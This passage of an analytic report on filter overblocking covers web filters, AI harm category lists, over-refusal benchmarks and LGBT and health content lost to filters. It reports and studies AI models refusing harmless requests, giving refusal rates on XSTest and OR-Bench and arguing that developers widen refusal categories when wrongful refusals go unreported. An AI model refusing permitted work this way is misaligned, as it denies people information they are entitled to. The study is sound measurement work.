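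The main reply to Haslam is that some of this widening is moral learning. Niemi and Young (2016), in *Justice and the Moral Lexicon*, recall that in 1993 the columnist Charles Krauthammer complained about the growing recognition of child abuse and date rape. They argue that broader concepts let mistreated groups have their experiences recognised, and that this recognition helped reduce violence. They also accuse Haslam of worrying more about people who might be wrongly accused than about possible victims. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a book by the philosopher Matthew Congdon lists "genocide", "racism", "hate speech" and "sexual harassment" as concepts that had to be developed before they could become matters of settled moral fact.

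Haslam accepts that broader concepts bring benefits as well as costs, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. For measuring overblocking, the reply means that growth in a category is not in itself an error. A new case may involve the same harm as the old ones, and earlier rule-writers may have overlooked it. But a filter acts on requests rather than on the harm itself, so a broader idea of abuse that helps a victim name what happened may also lead a filter to block the victim's question about it.

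### Categories broader than the law behind them

In June 2003 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, and the Online Policy Group published a study of two school filters, N2H2's Bess and SurfControl. The researchers searched the web for topics that American states require schools to teach, then checked which of the resulting pages the filters blocked. EFF (2003) reported that only 1 to 3 percent of the blocked pages met the criteria of CIPA, the school filtering law.

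The researchers judged a sample spread evenly over each product's blocked pages. They rejected "I know it when I see it" as too subjective, and asked instead what an American court would reasonably find that CIPA required schools to block. The law covers only images, so they also tried a broader test that included text:

| Filter | Blocked pages judged | Outside CIPA | Outside CIPA even if it covered text |
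|---|---|---|---|
| N2H2 Bess | 294 | 291 (99%) | 289 (98%) |
| SurfControl | 324 | 315 (97%) | 309 (95%) |

Both groups had reasons to dislike filters, and their own researchers judged what a court would find. They partly guarded against bias by also rating the same pages under an independent industry system. At most 5 percent of the Bess sample and 9 percent of the SurfControl sample had a relevant rating for nudity or sexual material, which included passionate kissing. The report's margins of error, 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points, are too narrow for samples of this size. A standard calculation gives about 1.1 and 1.8 points, but nearly all the blocks still fall outside the law's scope.

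Some of these blocks were mistakes. SurfControl labelled a guide to punctuation "Adult/Sexually Explicit". Depending on the product, between a third and a half of the blocked curriculum pages had the wrong label. The rest had labels that seemed correct, yet almost none of those pages met the legal test either. Better labelling would therefore have left much of the gap in place, because the vendors' categories covered far more than the law did.

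N2H2, the company behind the Bess filter, had a "Free Pages" category for sites on free hosting services, which caught a school's page about its community partners. Its "Electronic Commerce" category covered shopping sites on the grounds that many of them sold things the company would normally block under other categories, such as weapons or pornography. Bess blocked the proceedings of computer science conferences under that category. A category like this covers sites where harmful material might appear, so it can grow very large even if the definition of pornography stays the same.

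The study is limited as evidence of growth because it tested the filters only once. It shows that their categories were broader than CIPA required, but not when they became so. Schools may also have had other reasons to block shopping sites, and EFF acknowledged that the law on this was unsettled. Searches about school subjects turn up little pornography, which raises the share of blocks that are wrongful. In the configurations the researchers thought schools were most likely to use, the filters blocked between 0.36 and 3.24 percent of all the pages. They also missed nine pages that CIPA would probably have required schools to block.

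### Successive lists of AI harms

Online companies have long revised their written rules as new problems appeared. In *SoK*, Singhal, Ling and colleagues (2022) compared 14 social media platforms and found that all banned certain kinds of abuse, but their rules differed on much of the rest.

AI developers revise their lists too. Llama Guard is a safety classifier that Meta publishes for other developers to use. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a service that scores text against a set of harm categories. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a list for testing how safely models respond. The number of categories changed as follows:

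| List | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 6 (December 2023) | 11 (April 2024), 14 (July 2024) |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 7 (August 2022) | 11 (2023), 13 (September 2024) |
| MLCommons | 13 (April 2024) | 12 (December 2024) |

Llama Guard's list grew from six categories to 14 in eight months, partly because Meta divided existing categories. Eight of the 11 categories in the second version cover much the same subjects as the original six. Meta split "Violence and Hate", for example, and divided criminal planning into several kinds of crime. It also moved guns and drugs, which had been separate categories, into non-violent crime. The three new subjects were specialised advice (such as medical or legal advice), privacy and intellectual property. The third version added defamation, elections and the abuse of code interpreters, which are tools that let a model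 run programs.

OpenAI added six categories over two years, but only two covered new subjects, namely harassment and advice on how to commit illegal acts. The other four subdivided existing categories, and included separate labels for statements of intent to self-harm and for instructions on how to do it. A developer who already blocked everything under "self-harm" would block nothing more because of those two labels. The category for illegal acts covered requests about shoplifting, which none of the original seven had covered.

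The MLCommons list got shorter because elections became part of specialised advice. Over the same period, the number of categories for which MLCommons had test prompts rose from 7 to 12. Testing therefore became broader, although a count of headings would have suggested that the list had narrowed.

The number of categories is a poor measure of how much a system blocks. A developer can split one category into five without blocking more requests, or keep the same headings and rewrite a definition so that it covers twice as much. It is more useful to identify the requests that fall under at least one category in the new version but none in the old. Even then, a published list only provides labels. A developer using OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for example, decides which labels to act on and how high a score must be to trigger action.

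### The newest classes

The classes that Anthropic blocks on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 now go beyond cybersecurity and biology. One is distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers to copy its abilities. Another is a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, including the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, the design of AI chips, and low-level code for certain unusual chips. Anthropic at first kept the safeguard for these tasks invisible to users.

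In Haslam's terms, this is outward growth, to new kinds of cases. Anthropic explains on its help page for the two models what harm it fears from misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but names no harm for model development. That makes overblocking harder to judge, because a university group training a small model on several machines may ask some of the same questions as a rival laboratory. A critic can say that a blocked question about snake venom had nothing to do with weapons, but there is no equally clear test for a blocked question about training infrastructure until the developer says what the block is meant to prevent.

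Cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments and private messages, is the latest addition. "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography", published on December 5, 2026, says that each company separately found weaknesses in some current methods while testing unreleased models. The companies said they were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They have direct evidence of a real danger, which N2H2 did not have for its shopping category. But cryptographers find out whether a method is secure by trying to break it, so a safeguard against new attacks could easily stop their work too, depending on what the companies choose to block.

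### Unequal blame

When a model answers a harmful request, its developer may later see the answer in a newspaper or, as Anthropic did in June, in a report to the government. A wrongful refusal usually goes unreported. The user rewords the question, tries another product or gives up, and the developer may never learn that the request was harmless.

A refusal category can widen when a developer doesn't hear about most wrongful refusals. Suppose that letting a harmful request through does ten times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. Blocking a request then does less damage on average than allowing it if the chance that it is harmful is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. But if the developer hears about only one in ten wrongful refusals and gives the rest no weight, a missed harm seems a hundred times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The developer then blocks any request with more than a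 1 in 101 chance of being harmful, or about 1 percent. That includes requests with a 1 to 9 percent chance of being harmful, even though blocking them does more damage on average than allowing them.

The ratio of ten is only an illustration, and a far higher one might be right for biological weapons. Unequal blame better explains wide blocks on ordinary subjects, where failing to block a harmful request is embarrassing but not catastrophic.

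The imbalance also affects what reviewers learn. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, people narrowed a rare category when they heard about all their errors, most of which were false alarms. A reviewer at an AI company who hears mainly about missed harms learns to widen it instead. Anthropic asks users to report wrongful blocks and says it uses the reports to narrow its safeguards, but this depends on users taking the trouble to report them.

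Users can be charged for requests that are wrongly blocked. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and model development classifiers stop before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge when other classifiers stop a request at that stage. The company explains that these three had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. That limits the unfairness, but a biologist whose harmless question is blocked by one of them still pays for the request.

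Competition discourages this widening, because customers who get too many refusals can switch to a rival. Some newer models refuse less than their predecessors. Professional testers also make refusals visible, which puts pressure on developers who want to sell to scientists. When the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

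This pressure is uneven, however. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, so a buyer comparing overall scores would barely have noticed the refusals. The pressure is also weaker when rivals adopt similar limits. A cryptographer whose requests are refused by Anthropic's model may gain little by switching to OpenAI's, now that both companies are adding safeguards on the same subject.

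## Counting wrongful blocks and the price of stricter settings

Fable 5's refusals greatly lowered its score on one science test but hardly changed its score on Vals AI's overall index, because the refused questions made up a large share of the test and a tiny share of the index. The rate of wrongful blocks also depends on what the count is divided by, so the same filter can look excellent or terrible.

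### Two ways to divide the same mistakes

Paul Resnick, Derek Hansen and Caroline Richardson distinguished the two usual measures in *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* (2004), an article on how to test web filters:

Overblocking rate = acceptable items blocked ÷ all acceptable items

Wrongful share of blocks = acceptable items blocked ÷ all items blocked

Statisticians call the overblocking rate the false positive rate and the wrongful share the false discovery rate. The overblocking rate matters to a student looking for a harmless page because it is the chance that the filter will block it. Once a page is blocked, the wrongful share is the better guide to whether the block was a mistake.

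Heins, Cho and Feldman (2006), in *Internet Filters*, a review of filtering studies for the Brennan Center for Justice, repeat an example from the article in which two filters are applied to the same 100 acceptable sites. Filter A blocks 99 of them, along with 99 bad sites. Filter B blocks one acceptable site and one bad one. The wrongful share of blocks is 50 percent for both filters, but the overblocking rate is 99 percent for A and 1 percent for B.

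Resnick and his co-authors thought the overblocking rate was the better measure of lost information, because a tester can raise or lower the wrongful share by changing the number of acceptable sites in the test. Heins and colleagues correctly replied that a tester can manipulate either figure. For example, adding 10,000 weather forecasts that no filter would block lowers the overblocking rate without affecting the wrongful share.

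The choice of test items therefore matters as much as the formula. The 2004 article advised testers to collect sites by a repeatable method, such as taking every site a particular group visits. It also advised them to include enough sites in each category they want to report on, and to classify them by the same rule they are testing.

### Peacefire's thousand domains

*Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs* (Haselton, 2000) measured the share of blocked sites that were wrongly blocked. Haselton ran the first 1,000 working addresses from a list of all .com domains through popular filters and checked whether each site blocked as pornography was pornographic.

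| Filter | Sites blocked | Blocked wrongly | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurfWatch | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Cyber Patrol | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| SafeServer | 29 | 10 | 34% |
| Bess | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| AOL Parental Controls | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Cyber Patrol did very badly in this test, but the results also give a rough overblocking rate. SafeServer correctly blocked 19 pornographic sites on the list, so about 980 of the 1,000 were acceptable. Cyber Patrol wrongly blocked 17 of those, or 1.7 percent. Its maker could truthfully have advertised that it left more than 98 percent of acceptable sites alone, and Haselton could truthfully have answered that four out of five of its blocks were mistakes. Cyber Patrol also missed at least 15 of the 19 pornographic sites that SafeServer caught.

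The counts are too small to give precise error rates. Cyber Patrol made 17 errors in 21 blocks, which by a standard calculation means its long-run share of wrongful blocks could be anywhere from 58 to 95 percent. AOL's one error in five blocks is consistent with almost any share up to about 70 percent, and Haselton warned readers not to treat the 20 percent figure as accurate. The test is good evidence that some filters made many mistakes, but it can't be used to rank the better products.

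Haselton published his SurfWatch results in August 2000, before he had finished testing the other filters. By October, N2H2 had corrected the errors its filter, Bess, made among roughly the first 1,000 domains, but none of the errors he had found further down the list. He concluded that the company had corrected only the part of the list he had made public, so he tested Bess on the next 1,000 domains instead.

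Resnick, whom a library district in Washington State had hired as an expert witness in a lawsuit over its filter, later objected to Haselton's sampling method. For that case Haselton had tested a random sample of all domains, which contained neither google.com nor yahoo.com. Resnick suspected that library users mostly visit popular sites and that the vendor would classify those more carefully, and his own study for the case supported both suspicions. He also criticised Haselton for classifying the sites without a second person to check his judgements, though Resnick's own raters did not always agree.

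In the earlier case about CIPA in libraries, government expert Cory Finnell reached a much lower figure than Peacefire's. He found that 7 to 15 percent of the blocked sites he analysed from public libraries were wrongly blocked, according to the plaintiffs' proposed findings, which the ACLU put online. The two results can both be right because Finnell and Haselton used different criteria and samples. Finnell counted a block as wrong only if the site fell outside the vendor's own categories. Haselton asked whether the site was pornographic, and he tested obscure domains that a library user might never visit.

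### Why most blocks can be wrong

The wrongful share also depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful items are among everything the filter sees. Let p be the base rate, c the share of harmful items the filter catches, and f the overblocking rate. Then:

Acceptable items blocked per harmful item blocked = ((1 − p) × f) ÷ (p × c)

If harmful items are rare, p is small and the result is large, even for a filter that makes few mistakes.

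Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, measured all of these quantities for the US Justice Department in 2005 and 2006, when it was defending the Child Online Protection Act, a 1998 law that would have made commercial pornography sites check visitors' ages. To win, the department had to show that filters could not protect children as well while restricting less speech, so poor filter performance would help its case. Stark designed the experiments and drew the samples, while a consulting firm classified the pages and ran the filters.

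*The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering* describes random samples of about 40,000 pages from the MSN search index and 11,000 from Google's. About 1.1 percent of the pages in each index were adult entertainment. The strictest filter, the Mature Teen setting of AOL's parental controls, blocked 91 percent of the adult pages and 23 to 24 percent of the clean ones.

In a sample of 10,000 pages from Google's index, about 110 are adult pages, and the AOL filter blocks 100 of them. Stark estimated that the filter also blocks 22.6 percent of the clean pages in that index, or 2,235 of the other 9,890. The filter therefore blocks about 22 clean pages for every adult page it blocks, so about 96 percent of its blocks are wrong. For MSN's index, it blocks 23 clean pages for every adult page.

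Stark also tested the top ten results from a sample of ordinary searches on AOL, MSN and Yahoo!, which he obtained by subpoena, and from the 685 most popular searches on a commercial list. The last two columns below follow from his rates and the formula above.

| Filter | Pages tested | Adult pages | Overblocking rate | Clean pages blocked per adult page blocked | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
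| AOL Mature Teen | Google index | 1.1% | 22.6% | 22 | 96% |
| AOL Mature Teen | Ordinary searches | 1.7% | 12.5% | 7.7 | 89% |
| AOL Mature Teen | Most popular searches | 14.1% | 19.6% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Norton, custom setting | Google index | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.9 | 66% |
| Norton, custom setting | Most popular searches | 14.1% | 2.9% | 0.2 | 16% |

Stark gives slightly lower ratios for the AOL filter, 7.6 for ordinary searches and about 1.1 for popular ones. Either way, the ratio falls from 22 for the Google index to little more than 1 for popular searches, although the filter blocked nearly the same share of clean pages in both. Almost all of the fall is due to the share of adult pages, which was about 13 times as large in the popular searches.

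Norton's overblocking rate rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percent on popular searches, but its wrongful share fell from 66 to 16 percent. A tester who reported only the wrongful share would have concluded that the filter worked much better on popular searches, even though it was about three times as likely to block a clean page there.

The ACLU was challenging the law, and the Sun Journal reported that its lawyer Chris Hansen cited Stark's work as proof that filters are more than 90 percent effective. His figure was accurate for the strictest filter but left out the clean pages that filter blocked. SafeEyes, also in the study, caught 84 percent of the adult pages in Google's index and blocked only 3.3 percent of the clean ones. For every 10,000 pages in the index, replacing SafeEyes with the AOL filter would have blocked about eight more adult pages and 1,900 more clean ones.

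Stark counted a page as clean only if it had no nudity and no reference to sex. A page about contraception would not have qualified, so his overblocking rates leave out the pages a filter is most likely to mistake for pornography. Some of the clean pages may also have fallen under other AOL categories. In a 2001 Australian test that Heins and colleagues summarise, the Mature Teen setting also blocked about 60 percent of racist sites and a quarter of sites about bomb-making. The 22-to-1 ratio measures the setting only as a pornography filter, though AOL designed it to block other material too.

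### British broadband and mobile filters

In 2013 the British government persuaded internet providers to offer every customer a filter. *An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters* (Rowe and King, 2015), a study from Lancaster University and the Open Rights Group, tested eight of these filters with software that requested web addresses through each provider. It used a volunteer-run directory of websites to work out what each filter should have blocked under its published settings, and compared that with the test results.

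Rowe and King's results table gives false positive rates of 0.002 to 0.006, which means overblocking of 0.2 to 0.6 percent. Their summary gives 2 to 6 percent, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. Another accuracy score in the table, the Matthews correlation coefficient, supports the smaller figures. For the provider BT, the reported score of 0.505 fits an overblocking rate of 0.6 percent, whereas 6 percent would give about 0.47.

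By that measure the British filters were far better than AOL's. By the wrongful share they were poor, since between 52 and 92 percent of their blocks were wrong. Vodafone and TalkTalk even change places depending on the measure:

| Filter | Unwanted pages blocked | Overblocking rate | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone | 57% | 0.3% | 92% |
| TalkTalk | 18% | 0.5% | 52% |

Vodafone's filter blocked a smaller share of acceptable pages than TalkTalk's and caught three times as large a share of unwanted ones, yet nearly all its blocks were mistakes. The base rate again explains this. TalkTalk's filter covered many more subjects, including drugs, alcohol and tobacco. The published rates imply that about 1 page in 40 should have triggered TalkTalk's filter, against roughly 1 in 2,000 for Vodafone's. A filter that covers more subjects has more pages to block correctly, which lowers the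 share of its blocks that are wrongful.

The shares of blocks counted as wrongful are probably somewhat too high for the broadband providers. The directory had no category for hate or self-harm, which those providers said they blocked, so a correct block on a racist site could count as an error. The directory also covered only 85 percent of the addresses. Rowe and King found that the filters' measured accuracy declined over the months of the study. They attributed the decline to a change in the sites tested, which were at first the most popular ones and later included less well-known sites submitted by the public. Resnick's objection to random domains was also based on the difference between popular and obscure sites.

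### The price of the last step

A school administrator usually has one filter and must choose how strict to make it. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (JAMA, 2002), Richardson, Resnick and colleagues measured how much more health information filters wrongly block at each stricter setting.

The researchers imitated teenagers searching the web, using 24 health searches and six pornography searches chosen from terms that people had often typed into search engines. The health terms ranged from diabetes and breast cancer to pregnancy prevention and abortion. Entering the terms into six search engines popular with teenagers produced 3,987 results. Two raters classified 2,467 of them as health information, 516 as pornography and 1,004 as neither. To count as pornography, a site had to show genitals or a sexual act, seem designed to arouse,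 and have no apparent educational or scientific purpose. The researchers also collected 586 health sites that Yahoo! and Google recommended for teenagers.

They then tested six products common in schools and libraries, namely SmartFilter, 8e6, Websense, Cyber Patrol, Symantec Web Security and N2H2, each at three settings. They tested AOL's parental controls, a home product, at two. These were the averages for the school and library products:

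| Setting | Subjects blocked | Pornography blocked | Health pages blocked | Blocked for "safe sex", "condom" or "gay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | Pornography | 87% | 1.4% | About 10% |
| Intermediate | Also nudity, illegal drugs and weapons | 90% | 5% | 20–25% |
| Most restrictive | Everything a school or library might plausibly block | 91% | 24% | 50–60% |

The last column covers only non-pornographic results. The setting mattered much more than the choice of product. At the least restrictive setting, the products blocked between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of health pages, while changing the setting could multiply the average share blocked by 17.

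Moving from the least restrictive setting to the intermediate one blocked another 3 percent of the pornography, or about 15 of the 516 pages, and another 3.6 percent of the health information, or about 89 of the 2,467 pages. The intermediate setting therefore blocked roughly six more health pages for each additional pornographic page.

Moving from the intermediate to the most restrictive setting blocked about five more pornographic pages and 469 more health pages, or about 91 health pages for each pornographic one. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true ratio could be as low as 43 or far higher than 91.

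At the most restrictive setting, the filters blocked about 592 health pages and 470 pornographic ones, or 1.3 health pages for each pornographic page. The next setting down already blocked nearly all the same pornography, so the relevant comparison is between the two settings. An administrator who saw only the overall ratio would miss this and might think the most restrictive setting somewhat too strict but tolerable.

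The number of health pages blocked for each additional pornographic page blocked depends on the mix of pages in the test, as Stark's ratio did, but the percentages don't. The last step blocked another 19 percent of health pages and another 1 percent of the pornography. To justify this step as protection against pornography, an administrator would have to believe that letting through one pornographic page does more harm than blocking about 90 pages of health information.

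The extra categories in the strict setting were not meant to stop pornography, so a school that wanted to block gambling or chat sites got some benefit that the study did not measure. But the school could have chosen those categories individually, and it is hard to see why students should lose a quarter of all health information to block them. The blocked pages at the most restrictive setting included the federal government's diabetes resources.

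*See No Evil* (2002), a summary by KFF, which commissioned the research, concluded that filters could block pornography without seriously impeding health searches if schools avoided the most restrictive settings. The researchers thought that bad spelling and poor search skills hindered teenagers more than filters did at the mildest setting. Heins and colleagues objected that using an error rate assumes web pages are interchangeable, when the blocked page may be the only one with the answer someone needs. This objection matters more for a teenager searching for "gay" than for one searching for diabetes, on which there were hundreds of pages. Even when set to block only pornography, the filter blocked about one in ten results for "gay".

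The study found that 63 percent of health pages were blocked by at least one product at the strictest setting. Some readers misquoted this figure, and one article presented it as the general rate of blocking. Because a student uses only one filter, the average across products, 24 percent, is a better estimate of the share of health pages that would be blocked for her. The larger number does show how much the vendors disagreed about which pages to block.

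### Trick questions for chatbots

Researchers who began measuring over-refusal in AI systems had no list of addresses to run, as web testers did. Ordinary questions rarely provoked a refusal, so they wrote questions that sounded dangerous but weren't.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, including questions about where to buy a can of coke and how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6 percent. Without that system prompt, it fully refused 14 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent.

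GPT-4's figure depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose. It fully refused 16 prompts, and 13 of those asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Without that type of prompt, its rate would have been 1.3 percent. Nobody knows how often real users ask such questions, but it is surely less often than the one in ten used in the test.

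Newer models soon answered almost all of the XSTest prompts, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues automated the writing of test prompts in *OR-Bench* (2024). A language model wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one into five that were meant to be harmless but still provoke a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe, which left 80,000 prompts. *OR-Bench* also includes a hard set of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

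Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones from the hard set was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of the models that refused harmful prompts most often were also among those that refused harmless ones most often. This resembles the trade-off between filter settings in the JAMA study, but it compares different models rather than one model at different settings. Newer models tended to refuse fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors, which suggests that better training can ease the trade-off.

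Some of the prompts labeled harmless may have been harmful. Cui and colleagues found that their voting models passed 16 percent of harmful prompts as safe. They calculated that if a tenth of the candidates were harmful before the vote, 1.8 percent of those that passed would be harmful, and they said the true starting share was lower. That error is small for the full collection of 80,000, but it amounts to 1,440 prompts, more than the entire hard set. The hard set may contain a larger share of harmful prompts, because choosing prompts that several models refused tends to pick out the harmful ones.

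Research from 2026 still finds the trade-off, though its size varies with the method. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how stronger safety training can make a model refuse prompts that only look toxic, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making a small open model, Qwen3-8B, resist jailbreaks. The original model refused 53 percent of OR-Bench's hard set. An older method, which trains on thousands of harmful prompts, raised this to 99 percent. Their new method, which trains on 66 statements about personality, raised it to only 66 percent, with comparable resistance to jailbreaks.

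The researchers called 66 percent close to the original 53. That is still a quarter more refusals, but the gap between 66 and 99 shows that developers can get similar protection with very different refusal rates. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports an even better trade-off. When a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a helpful answer are usually still among the candidates for its next word. Adjusting how the model chooses among them cut refusals of harmless prompts by 10.35 percent on average across five test sets, while refusals of malicious prompts rose by 0.13 percent.

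### From test prompts to real traffic

The researchers behind OR-Bench built its hard set from harmless prompts that other models had refused, because random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals. A model's 66 percent refusal rate on this set can help compare it with other models, but it doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests in ordinary use.

To estimate how often real users are wrongly refused, a tester would also need to know how often they send requests like the ones in the test. Suppose one harmless request in 1,000 resembles the hard set. Raising the refusal rate on such requests from 53 to 66 percent would then cause one extra refusal in about 7,700 harmless requests, and most people would never notice. If half of a security researcher's requests were of that kind, the same change would cause one extra refusal in about 15 requests.

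Tests limited to one subject don't solve this problem by themselves. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused from 0.6 to 94.9 percent of the same biology prompts, but how often a working biologist is refused still depends on what she asks.

Developers have the opposite kind of figure. They can count how much of their real traffic a classifier flags, as Anthropic did when it reported 0.05 percent for its two-stage system in December 2025. Such a figure avoids the problem of artificial prompts, but it doesn't reveal how many of the flags were mistakes. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of every million requests and catches 95 percent of the harmful ones:

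| Harmful requests per million | Caught | Harmless requests flagged | Overblocking rate | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 405 | 0.04% | 81% |
| 400 | 380 | 120 | 0.01% | 24% |

These numbers are illustrative. In the top row, the classifier has the same wrongful share as Cyber Patrol in 2000, while in the bottom row three quarters of its flags are right. Someone who knew only that the classifier flagged 0.05 percent of traffic could not tell the two cases apart. People would have to read a random sample of the flagged requests and judge them against the written rule. Finding the overblocking rate would also require an estimate of the number of harmless requests, which is easy to make when nearly all requests are harmless.

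A classifier that flags a small share of all traffic can still flag a large share of one field's requests. To find the largest share it could be flagging, divide the share of all traffic it flags by the field's share of traffic. If toxicologists' questions made up 0.1 percent of traffic, a classifier that flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic could be flagging half of them. If their questions made up 0.05 percent or less, it could be flagging all of them.

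That is an upper limit, and real classifiers flag content on more than one subject. But filters' mistakes do tend to cluster in certain subjects. In a European test from 2001 that Heins and colleagues describe, ten web filters at their strictest settings wrongly blocked an average of 9 percent of harmless sites. Many of those sites were easy to classify, such as search engines and news sites. The filters blocked 19 percent of sex education sites and 22 percent of sites on gay and lesbian issues. Anthropic's 2025 chemical weapons classifier likewise added far more refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

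A developer that wants to know how often its safeguards wrongly block toxicologists needs a sufficiently large, separate sample of toxicologists' questions. XSTest had 25 prompts of each type, so a single answer moved the rate for that type by four percentage points. If the true overblocking rate in a field is 1 percent, more than three quarters of samples of 25 harmless questions will contain no wrongful refusals. Even with 300 questions, a tester who found no wrongful refusals could say only that the rate is probably below 1 percent.

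## Who lost health and LGBT information to web filters

Web filters repeatedly blocked more legitimate information about sexual health and LGBT life than about other subjects. Even at their least restrictive settings, the filters in the JAMA study blocked about one in ten results for "gay".

Web filters blocked health and LGBT information in three ways. Software confused these pages with pornography because they share words with it. Some vendors sold a category that named gay people or their "lifestyle", which customers could switch on. Local administrators also chose to block the subject, or added their own rules that caught it. A more accurate classifier would reduce only the confusion over words. It would find more pages for a category about gay people, and it wouldn't change what administrators chose to block.

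### Words shared with pornography

Heins and colleagues report that SurfWatch's keyword matching blocked the Archie R. Dykes Medical Library at the University of Kansas because of the name "Dykes." Later products classified whole pages but still made some of the same mistakes.

Netsweeper is a Canadian filter that schools use and that internet providers in several countries apply to their customers' connections. *Planet Netsweeper* (2018), a report by the Toronto research group Citizen Lab, found that installations in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain classified Google searches for "gay" and "lesbian" as pornography. Few people would have seen those blocks, because Google normally encrypts searches, which hides the words from the filter. A more serious loss was the World Health Organization's pages on reproductive health and HIV, which some tests in the UAE and Kuwait also found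 blocked as pornography. The organization's page on bird flu was blocked under the same label, which suggests that the label had probably spread from the main address to the whole site. Citizen Lab couldn't always tell whether Netsweeper or a local operator had made such mistakes.

Filters in three countries blocked gay.com as pornography, match-making, "Alternative Lifestyles" or a tool for evading filters. Some of these labels may have been right when it was a social networking and personals site, but since 2016 the address had led to the Los Angeles LGBT Center.

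In Albuquerque, New Mexico, the public schools' GoGuardian filter blocked more than 1,580 websites with "gay" in the address between January and August 2023. *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine*, a WIRED magazine investigation, reported that some of these sites contained sexual content but many did not appear to. It gave no count for either group, so the filter's error rate can't be calculated from this figure.

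The filter also blocked a tenth grader's search for the single word "gay". Shellmarie Harris, the district's director of educational technology, said this shouldn't have happened. When she tried the search herself, the results included map listings for gay bars, and she guessed that the district's block on alcohol was responsible.

### Categories that name the group

Netsweeper defined its "Alternative Lifestyles" category to include "the full range of non-traditional sexual practices, interests and orientations". The company already had separate categories for pornography and nudity, and Citizen Lab concluded that "Alternative Lifestyles" served only to block non-pornographic LGBT content.

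Between August 2017 and April 2018, the researchers found 28 sites blocked under the category, all in the UAE. They included the Human Rights Campaign, the Gay Men's Health Centre and, apparently by mistake, the Catholic relief organisation Caritas. These were a small part of the study's 2,464 blocked addresses, but volunteers had compiled the lists of addresses to test, so the count is weak evidence of how many LGBT sites the category covered. Unlike school filters, these filters ran on ordinary internet connections, usually with no way to opt out, so a customer in the UAE who wanted to avoid them had to find a provider that didn't filter, if there was one.

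After a campaign by two rights groups, Netsweeper said it had dropped its "Alternative Lifestyles" category on December 25, 2018. When asked whether customers could still set the software to block LGBT content themselves, chief technology officer Lou Erdelyi answered that the company could not control how people used the tool, according to VICE's *Canadian Internet Filtering Company Says It's Stopped 'Alternative Lifestyles' Censorship*. Blocking LGBT content takes more work without the category, because an administrator must list the sites one by one.

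American schools had faced a similar dispute in 2011. That February, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began a campaign asking students to check whether their school's filter blocked LGBT sites. In *Don't Filter Me*, the ACLU objected that schools using a filter's LGBT category to block sites often left open those that condemned gay people or urged them to change.

MOREnet, a Missouri network that served schools, had used a single Netsweeper category to block LGBT content in more than 100 districts, and stopped after the ACLU complained. Another vendor, Lightspeed, removed a similar category. The ACLU then named five more companies with such filters, including Blue Coat, which called its category "LGBT", and Fortiguard, which used "Homosexuality". In eSchool News' *Companies respond to ACLU's 'Don't Filter Me' campaign* (2011), a Fortiguard vice president said he hadn't known that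 the filter blocked supportive material from students, and promised to change it.

When the campaign ended in October 2012, the ACLU (2012) reported that schools had overwhelmingly responded well. The ACLU was assessing its own campaign, but the vendors' changes support its account. Some companies kept their categories but rewrote the descriptions to explain that schools could block pornography without using those categories.

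### The Camdenton case

PFLAG (an organisation for the families and friends of gay people), three other website publishers, and a student using the name Jane Doe sued the Camdenton R-III School District in Missouri after it refused to change its web filter. *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* (2012), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, describes in unusual detail how one filter category went wrong.

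Camdenton had built its filter around URL Blacklist, a free set of block lists created by someone using the pseudonym "Dr. Guardian". The lists drew on DMOZ, a directory in which volunteers collected good informational websites. DMOZ had one heading for "sexuality" and another for "gay, lesbian, and bisexual", with subheadings such as history, law and religion. More than 99 percent of the sites under each heading were in URL Blacklist's "sexuality" filter. Because DMOZ volunteers chose sites for their quality, a good gay history site was more likely to be blocked than a poor one.

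PFLAG identified 41 supportive sites that the filter blocked and ran them through five other products designed to help schools comply with CIPA. None of the five blocked any of the sites. URL Blacklist generally put sites hostile to gay people under "religion", which Camdenton did not block, but it put Evangelicals Concerned, a religious group that supported gay people, under "sexuality". The label therefore depended on a site's opinion as well as its subject.

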